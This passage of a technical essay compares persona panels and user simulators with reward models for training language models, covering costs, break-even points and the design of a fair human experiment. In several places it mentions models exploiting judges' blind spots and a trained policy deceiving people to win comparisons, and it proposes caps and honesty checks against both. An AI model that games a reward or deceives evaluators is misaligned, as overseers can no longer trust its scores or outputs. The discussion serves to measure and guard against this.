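If the judge can't decide, it gives a 4 and the reward is 0.5. The reward is capped at 0.67, the value for a score of 5, so a 7 adds nothing more. Wang and colleagues added this cap because a reply that seems much more human than the real one has probably exploited the judge, which they had seen happen in early experiments.

Next, 360 people judged pairs of replies, one real and one simulated. In chatbot conversations, they mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that was only fine-tuned. On Reddit discussions, the rates were 50% and 41%. A perfect simulator would score 50%, so the 57% suggests the simulator had learned what people expect a human to sound like, which is slightly different from how the person being simulated writes.

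The method depends on a judge with 397 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Gul and colleagues found such a failure when they used LLM judges to reward natural-sounding conversations. The resulting simulators fooled a detector in 14% or 25% of conversations, depending on the judge's scoring method, while a simulator trained without any reward for naturalness did so in 42%. The best simulator, at 72%, was rewarded by a small detector that they retrained every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The worst, at 11%, was rewarded by a detector trained only once.

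Wang and colleagues judged single replies and tested them on people, while Gul and colleagues judged whole conversations and tested them with software. Both studies based the reward only on what the simulated user says. A persona could sound exactly like a customer and still choose a product the customer wouldn't, so these methods don't show that a simulated audience would vote as real people do.

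### When is a grounded simulator just a reward model?

A simulator that gives each possible rating a probability can supply the mean rating, weighted by those probabilities, as a reward, as in Lee and colleagues' direct rating. If a developer has fine-tuned the simulator to make people's recorded ratings more probable, it is a reward model fitted to ratings, much as Jung and An's headline model is a reward model fitted to clicks. Calling it a simulated user makes no difference if the developer uses only this mean. This holds whenever the audience reads one text and gives a verdict, as with a headline or a sales pitch.

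Like a reward model, a simulator trained on human data can become outdated as the assistant is trained. The assistant may lead conversations into situations missing from the simulator's training data and learn to exploit its unrealistic behaviour there. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones, or retraining the simulator on fresh conversations with people, although retraining brings back the expense of collecting human data.

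Simulated audiences and generative reward models can both write reasons for their ratings, so reasons do not distinguish the two. *TRACER* (2026), for example, describes a simulator, fine-tuned on real dialogues, that outputs a rationale, a score for the user's intent and a reply. Reasons can help a developer see why a draft failed, but they do not necessarily improve the rating. When Naous and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter simulator to give ratings without written thoughts, its ratings matched the reference slightly better (0.447 against 0.426), though its messages became less realistic. The thoughts were also Gemini's guesses, not users' own reports. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tied such statements more closely to people by training a simulator to state a stance or emotion that an LLM judge found consistent with the real person's reply.

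Specifying an audience doesn't require a simulator either. A reward model can take a description of the reader as part of its input, as Ryan and colleagues' did. The description is easy to change with either kind of model, but whether the scores then change in the right way depends on whether the training data included such readers.

The difference is clearest in conversations with several turns. A reward model can score a reply but can't write the user's next message, so it can't be used to train the assistant to ask a question now and use the answer later. In Suh and colleagues' study, the gains with people came from having the simulator write the user's replies.

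A developer with real conversations may not need a simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant to write single replies to recorded conversations, using the same judges but no simulated user. On WildBench, this single-reply assistant beat every assistant trained with a role-player and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons against it. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply assistant. Suh and colleagues left the single-reply assistant out of their study with people, who might have noticed a larger difference over five turns.

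## What does each approach cost?

For a single short training run, a persona panel is usually cheaper than a reward model trained on human labels, but it becomes more expensive when there are enough outputs to score. How many that takes depends mostly on which language model simulates the personas and how much text it generates. A reward model trained on the panel's labels is far cheaper than either, but loses some of the panel's advantages.

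### Fixed costs and costs per output

Most of the cost of a reward model comes before it scores anything. The developer pays people to compare outputs, rents computers to fit the model, and may pay for more comparisons later as the policy changes. Once trained, the reward model scores an output in one pass through the network, without generating text.

A panel costs little to set up, but every persona has to read every output and write a reply. The total cost therefore grows with the number of outputs, the number of personas and the length of their replies.

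### Early estimates

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. Their simulated labels cost 0.6 cents each, 50 times less, but each label came from only one of 13 simulated annotators. A vote by all 13 would have cost about 7.8 cents per comparison, about a quarter of the price of a human comparison.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure used GPT-4's prices at the time and assumed two calls per label, one for each order of the summaries. The human figure was Google Cloud's list price for a person to read about 300 words and classify them. The human figure left out the cost of training labellers, and the AI figure left out setting up the labelling. At these prices, labels from 20 personas would have cost $1.14 per comparison (5.7 cents each before rounding), more than the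 human label.

### Prices in late 2026

Model calls have become much cheaper since then. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $0.50 per million output tokens for gpt-6-luna, its cheapest flagship model. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the same prices for Claude Haiku 5.5. The next models up, gpt-6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, cost 20 times as much. With gpt-6-luna, an AI label like Lee and colleagues' would cost about 0.02 cents, roughly 1/250 of their estimate.

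The cost of human labels has changed little. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour, and its usual fee for companies adds 42.8%. At that minimum rate, a one-minute comparison costs about 29 cents before tax. Longer texts and specialist readers cost more.

### The break-even point

Suppose a panel has $k$ personas and each call costs $c$, so that rating one output costs $kc$. A reward model needs $L$ human labels at a price of $h$ each, plus a training cost $T$, and then costs a small amount $f$ per output. The total costs for $N$ outputs are equal when

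$$kcN = Lh + T + fN, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{Lh+T}{kc-f}$$

For example, 50,000 labels at 30 cents each cost $15,000, and 20 personas at $0.0005 a call cost one cent per output. Ignoring $T$ and $f$, the break-even point is 1.5 million outputs. With gpt-6-luna or Haiku, $0.0005 pays for one call in which a persona reads 1,500 tokens and writes 700 (roughly 500 words). The table shows how the break-even point changes with shorter replies and more expensive models.

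| Model playing the personas | Tokens read and written | Price per call | Price per output, 20 personas | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna or Haiku 5.5 | 500 and 100 | $0.0001 | $0.002 | 7.5 million outputs |
| gpt-6-luna or Haiku 5.5 | 1,500 and 700 | $0.0005 | $0.01 | 1.5 million |
| gpt-6-sol or Sonnet 5.5 | 500 and 100 | $0.002 | $0.04 | 375,000 |
| gpt-6-sol or Sonnet 5.5 | 1,500 and 700 | $0.01 | $0.20 | 75,000 |

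The cheaper model may also be a worse judge. Haiku did worse than Sonnet in Jung and An's headline tests.

The costs of training and running the reward model barely change these results. The larger scorers that Liu and colleagues trained to give a rating immediately needed at most about 160 GPU-hours, or about $320 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. If scoring an output costs as much as having gpt-6-luna read 500 tokens, $f$ is $0.00005. Including both costs raises the break-even point from 1.5 million to 1.54 million outputs.

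The number of labels affects the break-even point much more. It falls to 300,000 outputs with the 10,000 labels that Dubois and colleagues collected, and rises to about 2.8 million with the 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset.

The formula gives a break-even point only if the panel costs more per output than the reward model, and a single generic rater may not. Lee and colleagues' direct rating needed no written reply, so it cost about as much per output as a reward model of the same size. A rater like this also requires no purchased labels, so it could stay cheaper however long training lasts.

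#### How many outputs does a run score?

OpenAI trained its summarization model for one million episodes. Lee and colleagues went through about 117,000 Reddit posts eight times, or roughly 940,000 summaries if the policy wrote one per post each time. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024 and eight samples per prompt. That is up to 1.2 million outputs if the batch size counts outputs, or 9.8 million if it counts prompts.

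A single run can therefore fall on either side of the break-even point. But developers rarely train only once, and they can reuse the same reward model. Five runs of a million outputs each would cost $50,000 with the one-cent panel and a little over $15,000 with the reward model. Best-of-n selection adds scoring costs for as long as people use the policy. When Dubois and colleagues chose the best of 1,024 answers to each of 805 test prompts, the reward model had to score about 824,000 answers. Scoring them with the panel would have cost over $8,000.

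Updating the reward model with new labels makes the panel cheaper by comparison. Two rounds of 10,000 new labels would add $6,000 to the reward model's cost and raise the break-even point to 2.1 million outputs.

The number of calls also depends on how the personas give their verdicts. In El and Zou's method, each vote compares two drafts, which takes half as many calls per output as rating each draft separately. But many newer training methods compare a whole group of outputs for the same prompt. With 20 personas, rating eight outputs separately takes 160 calls, while voting on every pair takes 560.

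These figures can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A cut of that size makes the break-even point about five times as high.

### Labelling once with the panel

A developer can also train a reward model on the panel's votes instead of human labels. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. At one cent per comparison, 50,000 panel labels cost $500. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for requests that can wait, which would reduce this to $250. The discount is little use when the panel rates the policy's outputs during training, because training can't continue until the scores arrive.

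The next table uses the full price for the labels and the assumptions above for training and scoring.

| Arrangement | Cost before policy training | Cost of scoring 1 million outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel rates every output | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reward model on 50,000 human labels | $15,320 | $50 | $15,370 |
| Reward model on 50,000 panel labels | $820 | $50 | $870 |

The distilled reward model becomes cheaper than the panel after about 82,000 outputs, so cost is a weak reason to use a panel directly in a long training run.

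Distilling the panel into a reward model also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. The reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, and Lee and colleagues' evaluators preferred responses from a model trained on direct ratings to those from one trained with a reward model distilled from the same rater. An ordinary reward model returns a single score, so the developer no longer sees which personas objected or why. Training it on vote shares would preserve how divided the panel was, and training it to predict a separate score for each persona would preserve who disagreed. Changing the audience means labelling the pairs again. The reward model learns the panel's errors too, and none of these steps corrects them.

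*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the panel's reasoning. Several LLMs, acting as general evaluators rather than audience members, judged pairs of chatbot answers, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. One question asked how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both answers incorrectly said 16 hours, and one evaluator preferred the answer with the clearer explanation. When another pointed out that shirts dry at the same time, the first became less confident but kept its vote. The evaluators still disagreed, so a final judge called it a tie. A 14-billion-parameter model then learned to write out such a discussion by itself. It was right on 74.5% of pairs in the benchmark JudgeBench, compared with 67.1% for the best of the other models tested.

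This model replaces several large ones, but it still has to write a discussion for every comparison, so it costs more to run than an ordinary reward model. It also depended on human labels, because Qian and colleagues started with 20,000 labelled pairs and kept only the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdicts matched the labels. Adapting the model to a new subject takes another 200 to 500 labelled examples, which cost about $60 to $145 at Prolific's prices.

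Labelling can be cheaper still if a language model writes programs to do it. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) compares two sets of labels for 20,000 pairs, one from GPT-4 and one from 80 such programs. The programs cost about 50 times less in model calls, and the reward models trained on their labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench. RewardBench measures general quality, so programs may still do worse at imitating a particular audience's tastes.

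### Time and hardware

If a developer runs the raters on rented or owned machines, the cost depends on GPU time rather than the number of calls. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. The judge needed that many because it had to write out its reasoning about every output. At $2 per GPU-hour, the judge would cost $7,680, or between 0.08 and 0.6 cents per output, depending on how one counts the outputs. Twenty personas that reasoned at the same length would need far more computing than this one judge.

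Reasoning judges also take more compute to train. Based on the training times that Liu and colleagues report, theirs took about 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 80 to 160 for judges that gave a score immediately. They limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required.

With a commercial model, the difficulty is the number of simultaneous requests. A training step with 1,024 outputs and 20 personas requires 20,480 calls. These can run in parallel, but vendors limit how fast a customer can send requests, and the policy can't be updated until the slowest call finishes.

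### Can reward models make do with fewer human labels?

Human labels make up almost all of the reward model's cost in these examples, so a method that needs fewer of them would change the comparison. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their policy, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000. At 30 cents per label, that would cut the cost of labels from $60,000 to $6,000 and lower the break-even point with the one-cent panel from 6 million outputs to 600,000.

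Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, rather than collecting all the labels on the starting policy's outputs. Part of the gain comes from this schedule, because the labels always concerned recent outputs.

The rest comes from choosing more useful pairs of answers to label. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win each possible pairing. Asghari and colleagues requested a label for the pair on which these predictions varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. A label comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no information, so the method selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

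However, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback made these choices, not people, and it also judged the final win rates. It generated its choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model being trained used, which probably made them easier to learn than the choices of people who disagree or lose concentration. The experiment is good evidence that the method learns one consistent set of preferences efficiently, but the saving with real labellers could be smaller. The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving with a million labels, is extrapolated from at most 200,000 labels.

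The simulated labellers also answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 312 rounds. If people needed ten minutes for each round, training would be delayed by about 52 hours. A simulated panel could avoid this delay, and choosing informative pairs for it to label would also reduce the labelling cost.

### Costs that no price list shows

A developer who buys human labels can set some aside to test the reward model. A panel comes with no human labels, so the developer has to recruit people to check whether the panel's votes resemble human votes. A thousand one-minute comparisons would cost about $290 on Prolific, which is little compared with the cost of 50,000 training labels. But a panel that predicts one audience well may fail with another, so each new audience or task needs its own check. If these checks took 10,000 comparisons in total, they would cost about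 $3,000 and lower the break-even point from 1.5 million outputs to 1.2 million.

Having people evaluate the finished language model costs the same whether it was trained with a simulated audience or a reward model. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to test each model. Lee and colleagues had three people rank each of about 2,000 sets of outputs, which would cost at least $1,700 today.

The panel can also change when its vendor replaces a model. GPT-4o mini played all 20 of El and Zou's personas. OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice, and recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. The persona descriptions will still work, but the new model may vote differently, just as Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave different survey answers when playing the same personas. A switch during training would change the policy's target partway through.

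A developer who fine-tunes a simulator through a vendor can still lose access to it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, and its remaining fine-tuning customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A developer who needs a stable reward can run an open-weight model or a reward model on their own machines.

Suppliers of human labels can also shut down. Dubois and colleagues recruited their labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. Developers can still use labels they have already collected, and any reward model trained on them.

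OpenAI advises customers to run the same requests through the old and new models before switching. For a panel, this could mean keeping a set of 1,000 drafts and having both versions rate them, which would cost about $20 at one cent per draft for each version. The test would show whether the ratings had changed, but the developer would have to pay people again to learn which version was closer to the real audience.

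## What would a fair comparison have to show?

A fair comparison would train one copy of a language model with a simulated audience and another with a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then have people from the intended audience judge the results. None of the studies described so far did this with a persona panel. To justify replacing the reward model, the panel would have to produce a policy that people like about as much as the reward model's and that is no less honest. Ruling out a win rate below 45% for the panel's policy takes about 620 independent human judgements, and a realistic experiment needs two or three times as many.

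### Why accuracy is not enough

A fair comparison would have to train a model with each rater, because a rater's agreement with people on a fixed set of texts is a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by three accuracy tests and compares each ranking with how well the models train a policy. The highest correlation was only 0.37. The figures appear to come from just six reward models, so they are imprecise.

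Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that less accurate ratings can train better policies. They trained two small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 10.

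GPT-OSS-20B was the stronger of two judges. Its ratings agreed less with three larger models than its true-or-false verdicts did, for both policies and both subjects. Yet policies trained on its ratings scored higher than those trained on its verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589. With the weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

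Tied scores are one possible explanation. GRPO treats answers with equal scores the same. If six of the eight answers in a group score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy can't learn which of the six is best. Ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs for every combination of policy, judge and subject.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a formula for the effect when each answer simply passes or fails. With rewards of +1 and −1, the size of the update from one question satisfies

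$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \le M\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $M$ is a constant. If four of eight answers pass, $\sigma$ is 1. If only one passes, it is 0.66, and if all of them pass or all fail, it is zero.

However, ties don't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. When GPT-OSS-20B judged one policy's medical answers without writing reasons, all eight answers tied in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it wrote its reasons first. Yet the resulting policies scored almost the same (0.262 and 0.261 on one test, 0.323 and 0.321 on another). The accuracy figures for true-or-false verdicts and ratings are also hard to compare, because a verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses a little accuracy for every point of difference from the larger models' average. Another language model graded the trained policies, so the study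 doesn't show which ones people would prefer.

#### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more general account. A reward model that scores four drafts 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 may have them in exactly the right order, but it barely distinguishes them. The reward variance measures how far apart the scores are:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

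"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting that variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true standard and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy separately with each of several other scorers. One scorer ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. The policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the starting policy's outputs correctly. Across the scorers, improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on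 the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of scorers, one of which the researchers built to make the point.

Accuracy still matters, because the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner in longer training, and a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for best-of-n selection. The training algorithm matters too. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group, which cancels out any uniform shrinking of the scores but can't separate exact ties.

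In Maiorano's headline tests, the persona panel produced far fewer ties than the generic reader but picked the winner less often. Fewer ties could help in training and lower accuracy could hurt, so only a training experiment can show which rater would produce the better headline writer.

### When swapping people for personas only changes the panel

Kang (2026) makes a theoretical case for persona panels in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*. Kang proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the panel, like moving a product test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. The method under test must receive only the aggregate outcome, such as an average rating or a majority vote, and the evaluation must depend only on the submitted text, not on which method produced it.

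In the proof, a text $w$ receives an outcome $o$ drawn from a fixed distribution $Q(o \mid w)$, regardless of what the method submitted earlier. People and personas can have different distributions, $Q_{\text{hum}}$ and $Q_{\text{pers}}$, just as people in New York and Jakarta can. Kang acknowledges that the result may look almost tautological, but argues that it is useful because it gives developers two conditions they can check.

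The theorem does not show that the new panel resembles the right people. A panel that always votes for the longer text meets both conditions. So does one that favours the underlying model's own style, because that bias depends only on the text. A policy trained on such a panel's votes has a well-defined task, but it may succeed at that task without pleasing any customer.

El and Zou's simpler training method meets the first condition, since the policy learns only from which draft won. Their text feedback method does not, because the policy also learns to predict each audience member's written thoughts. Kang shows why this matters with an example of a two-member panel that reports only whether its members disagree. In one panel, each member approves of text A 10% of the time and text B 40% of the time. In another, the rates are 90% and 60%. Both panels disagree about A 18% of the time and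 about B 48% of the time, so their reports look the same even though the first panel prefers B and the second prefers A.

Now suppose the method can also see the first member's vote on A, and submits B next if that vote was favourable. It will submit B 10% of the time with the first panel and 90% with the second. Seeing individual responses lets the method react to features of the evaluators that can't be seen in the aggregate. In El and Zou's case, those features include the way gpt-4o-mini phrases its thoughts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover text feedback, though this doesn't mean that text feedback trains worse policies.

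#### How many personas does a panel need?

Kang also calculates how large a panel must be to tell two texts apart. If their average ratings differ by $\Delta$, individual personas' ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer accepts an error probability of $\delta$, a sufficient number of personas is

$$L = \frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

He applied this to advertisements for eight invented products, which Gemini 2.5 Flash rated using personas based on real people's survey answers. Telling an improved version from the original with 95% confidence took between 46 and 1,303 personas per advertisement, depending on the product, with an average of 469. These figures leave out the 5% of pairs that were hardest to separate. A random sample of 20 personas may therefore be too small to separate similar drafts reliably. A larger sample would separate them better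 but would not correct any errors that the personas share.

### When can LLM ratings stand in for human reactions?

Persson and colleagues ask when the effect of a change, such as a new headline, on an LLM's responses reveals its effect on people. Kang's theorem leaves this question open. The two effects need not be equal, because a developer can calibrate the LLM's ratings against human data, but calibration works only under two conditions.

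The first, surrogacy, requires the LLM's rating to capture everything about the change that affects people. If $W$ is the version shown, $Y^*$ the LLM's rating, $X$ the background information and $Y$ the human response, then

$$Y \perp W \mid X, Y^*$$

Surrogacy means that once we know the rating and the background, also knowing which version people saw doesn't help us predict how they responded. It fails if two headlines get the same rating but people click less on the one with a question mark.

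The other condition, comparability, requires the relationship between ratings and human responses to be the same in the new data as in the calibration data. Training a policy can change that relationship, because the policy may learn to produce drafts that get high ratings for reasons readers don't care about. The old calibration would then overestimate how well readers would respond to those drafts.

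Past data can show that surrogacy fails, but not that it will hold for a new kind of text. Persson and colleagues therefore call tests on LLM responses "correct only by assumption", while randomised tests on people are correct by design. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly argues that a close match on some tasks cannot guarantee valid conclusions about others.

Persson and colleagues consider surrogacy least plausible for a general-purpose model that has only been prompted. Fine-tuning on a product's ordinary usage records should help somewhat, but those records don't show how people respond to a change. They expect the best results from fine-tuning on randomised tests that resemble the new one, which is a reason for the experiment to include a simulator fine-tuned on such tests.

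### Designing the experiment

The experiment would compare the five arrangements: a reward model fitted to human labels, one fitted to AI labels, a generic rater, a persona panel and a grounded simulator. Each would train a copy of the same starting policy, with the same prompts, optimiser and budget. Another copy would learn from randomly chosen drafts, to show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself.

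The budget should cover everything spent on the scorer, including any human data used to choose the personas or improve their prompts. The same language model should supply the AI labels, act as the generic rater and play the personas, so that differences between these arms don't come from the choice of model. The reward models should come from the same model family as the policy, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can seriously weaken training. The experiment should also use a second starting policy, because Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model varied with the starting policy.

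Identical training settings could favour one scorer, since some give drafts a wider range of scores than others. So each arm should get the same number of trial runs to find good settings. The researchers should also save each policy at several strengths of optimisation, for instance at KL divergences of 1, 4 and 10 from the starting model, because a scorer that gives the best results after light training may be the first to fail under heavy training. One group of people can choose the best version from each arm, but a different group should do the final comparison, because the versions chosen in the first round will have won partly by luck.

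The final judges should be members of the target audience who supplied no training data. They should see the two texts in random order without knowing how either was made. Kang cites evidence that people rate the same advice differently when it carries an AI label. The nearest existing design is the human study in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where people chose between assistants trained with different simulated users. That study had no arm with a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

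If the developer cares about behaviour, a randomised test with real readers or customers would be better, but it needs far more people. Detecting a rise in click rate from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 readers per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size).

### How many human judgements?

Saying that a panel can replace a reward model should mean that the policy trained with the panel is not worse than the one trained with the reward model by more than a margin fixed in advance. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small experiment will usually fail to find one.

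Suppose the developer wants to rule out a win rate below 45% for the panel's policy against the reward model's. If the two are in fact equally good, the required number of independent comparisons is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 620$$

Here $p$ is the true win rate of 50% and $d$ is its distance from the margin. The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accepting a policy at the margin to 5%, and 0.842 gives the experiment 80% power. Showing that one policy is better requires a different test, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 780 comparisons to detect a true win rate of 55% against 50%.

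A margin of 45% may be too low. When people judged the outputs, El and Zou's trained model beat the untrained one 56.2% of the time. If a reward model's policy had the same lead, the untrained model would win 43.8% of comparisons against it, so a panel's policy that won 45% would have kept almost none of the gain. Requiring the panel's policy to keep half the gain would raise the margin to about 47% and the number of comparisons needed to about 1,720. The reward model's policy must also clearly beat the starting policy, because otherwise a tie could mean that both methods failed.

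#### Repeated raters, prompts and training runs

These numbers assume that every answer is independent. In practice each person usually judges many pairs, and someone who dislikes long pitches will dislike them every time. If each person gives $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 25 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 2.2, so the experiment needs about 1,360 comparisons instead of 620. Repeated prompts have a similar effect, because one product may suit one policy's style. If ten people judge each prompt and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the factor rises by 0.9 to about 3.1. The experiment then needs about 1,920 comparisons, from 77 people across 192 prompts. These correlations are invented, but a pilot could estimate them. At the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends, plus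 its fee, 1,920 one-minute comparisons would cost about $550.

More answers cannot make up for too few training runs. In one of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, the average scores for two judging formats were 0.371 and 0.400, but repeated runs with the second format had a standard deviation of 0.071. Comparing a single run of each could easily have reversed the order. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The result from one pair could be off by 6 points, however many people judged it. With five pairs of runs, the experiment would need about 1,110 independent comparisons in total instead of 620.

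### Checking honesty and subgroups

A policy trained on the panel could pass this test by deceiving people as effectively as the policy trained on the reward model does. Separate checkers should therefore compare the claims in each text with its source, which the judges normally can't see. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of texts with a false claim takes about 1,140 texts from each policy. Some judges could also learn the facts after choosing and then choose again, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

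The panel's policy can tie overall and still do worse for one group. If it wins 52% of comparisons among four-fifths of the audience and 42% among the rest, its overall win rate is 50%. This is a realistic concern because *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that LLMs can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how it varies across groups. Testing with the 45% margin takes 620 independent comparisons per group. The researchers should name the groups in advance, since with enough groups one will look bad by chance.

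### Which results would favour each side?

| Result with people | Conclusion for this task and audience |
|---|---|
| The panel's policy clearly wins more than 45% against the reward model's, and passes the honesty and subgroup checks | The panel can replace the reward model |
| The panel's policy clearly wins less than 45% | The developer should keep the reward model |
| The win rate could be on either side of 45% | The experiment needs more comparisons or training runs |
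| The panel passes, but the generic rater does equally well | A prompted rater is enough, and the personas add nothing |
| The panel passes after light training but fails after heavy training | The panel suits short runs or choosing among a few drafts |
| The reward model on AI labels passes, but the prompted raters fail | A language model can replace the human labellers, but not the trained scorer |
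| Only the grounded simulator passes | The simulated audience needs data from real people |

A panel that fails could still be worth using if human labels are scarce. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring an LLM's predictions by the amount of human data needed to match them, and the same idea works for training. Researchers could fit reward models to 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 human comparisons and train a policy with each. If the policy trained with the panel lost to the 50,000-comparison policy but tied with the 10,000-comparison one, the panel would be worth about $3,000 of human labels at 30 cents each.
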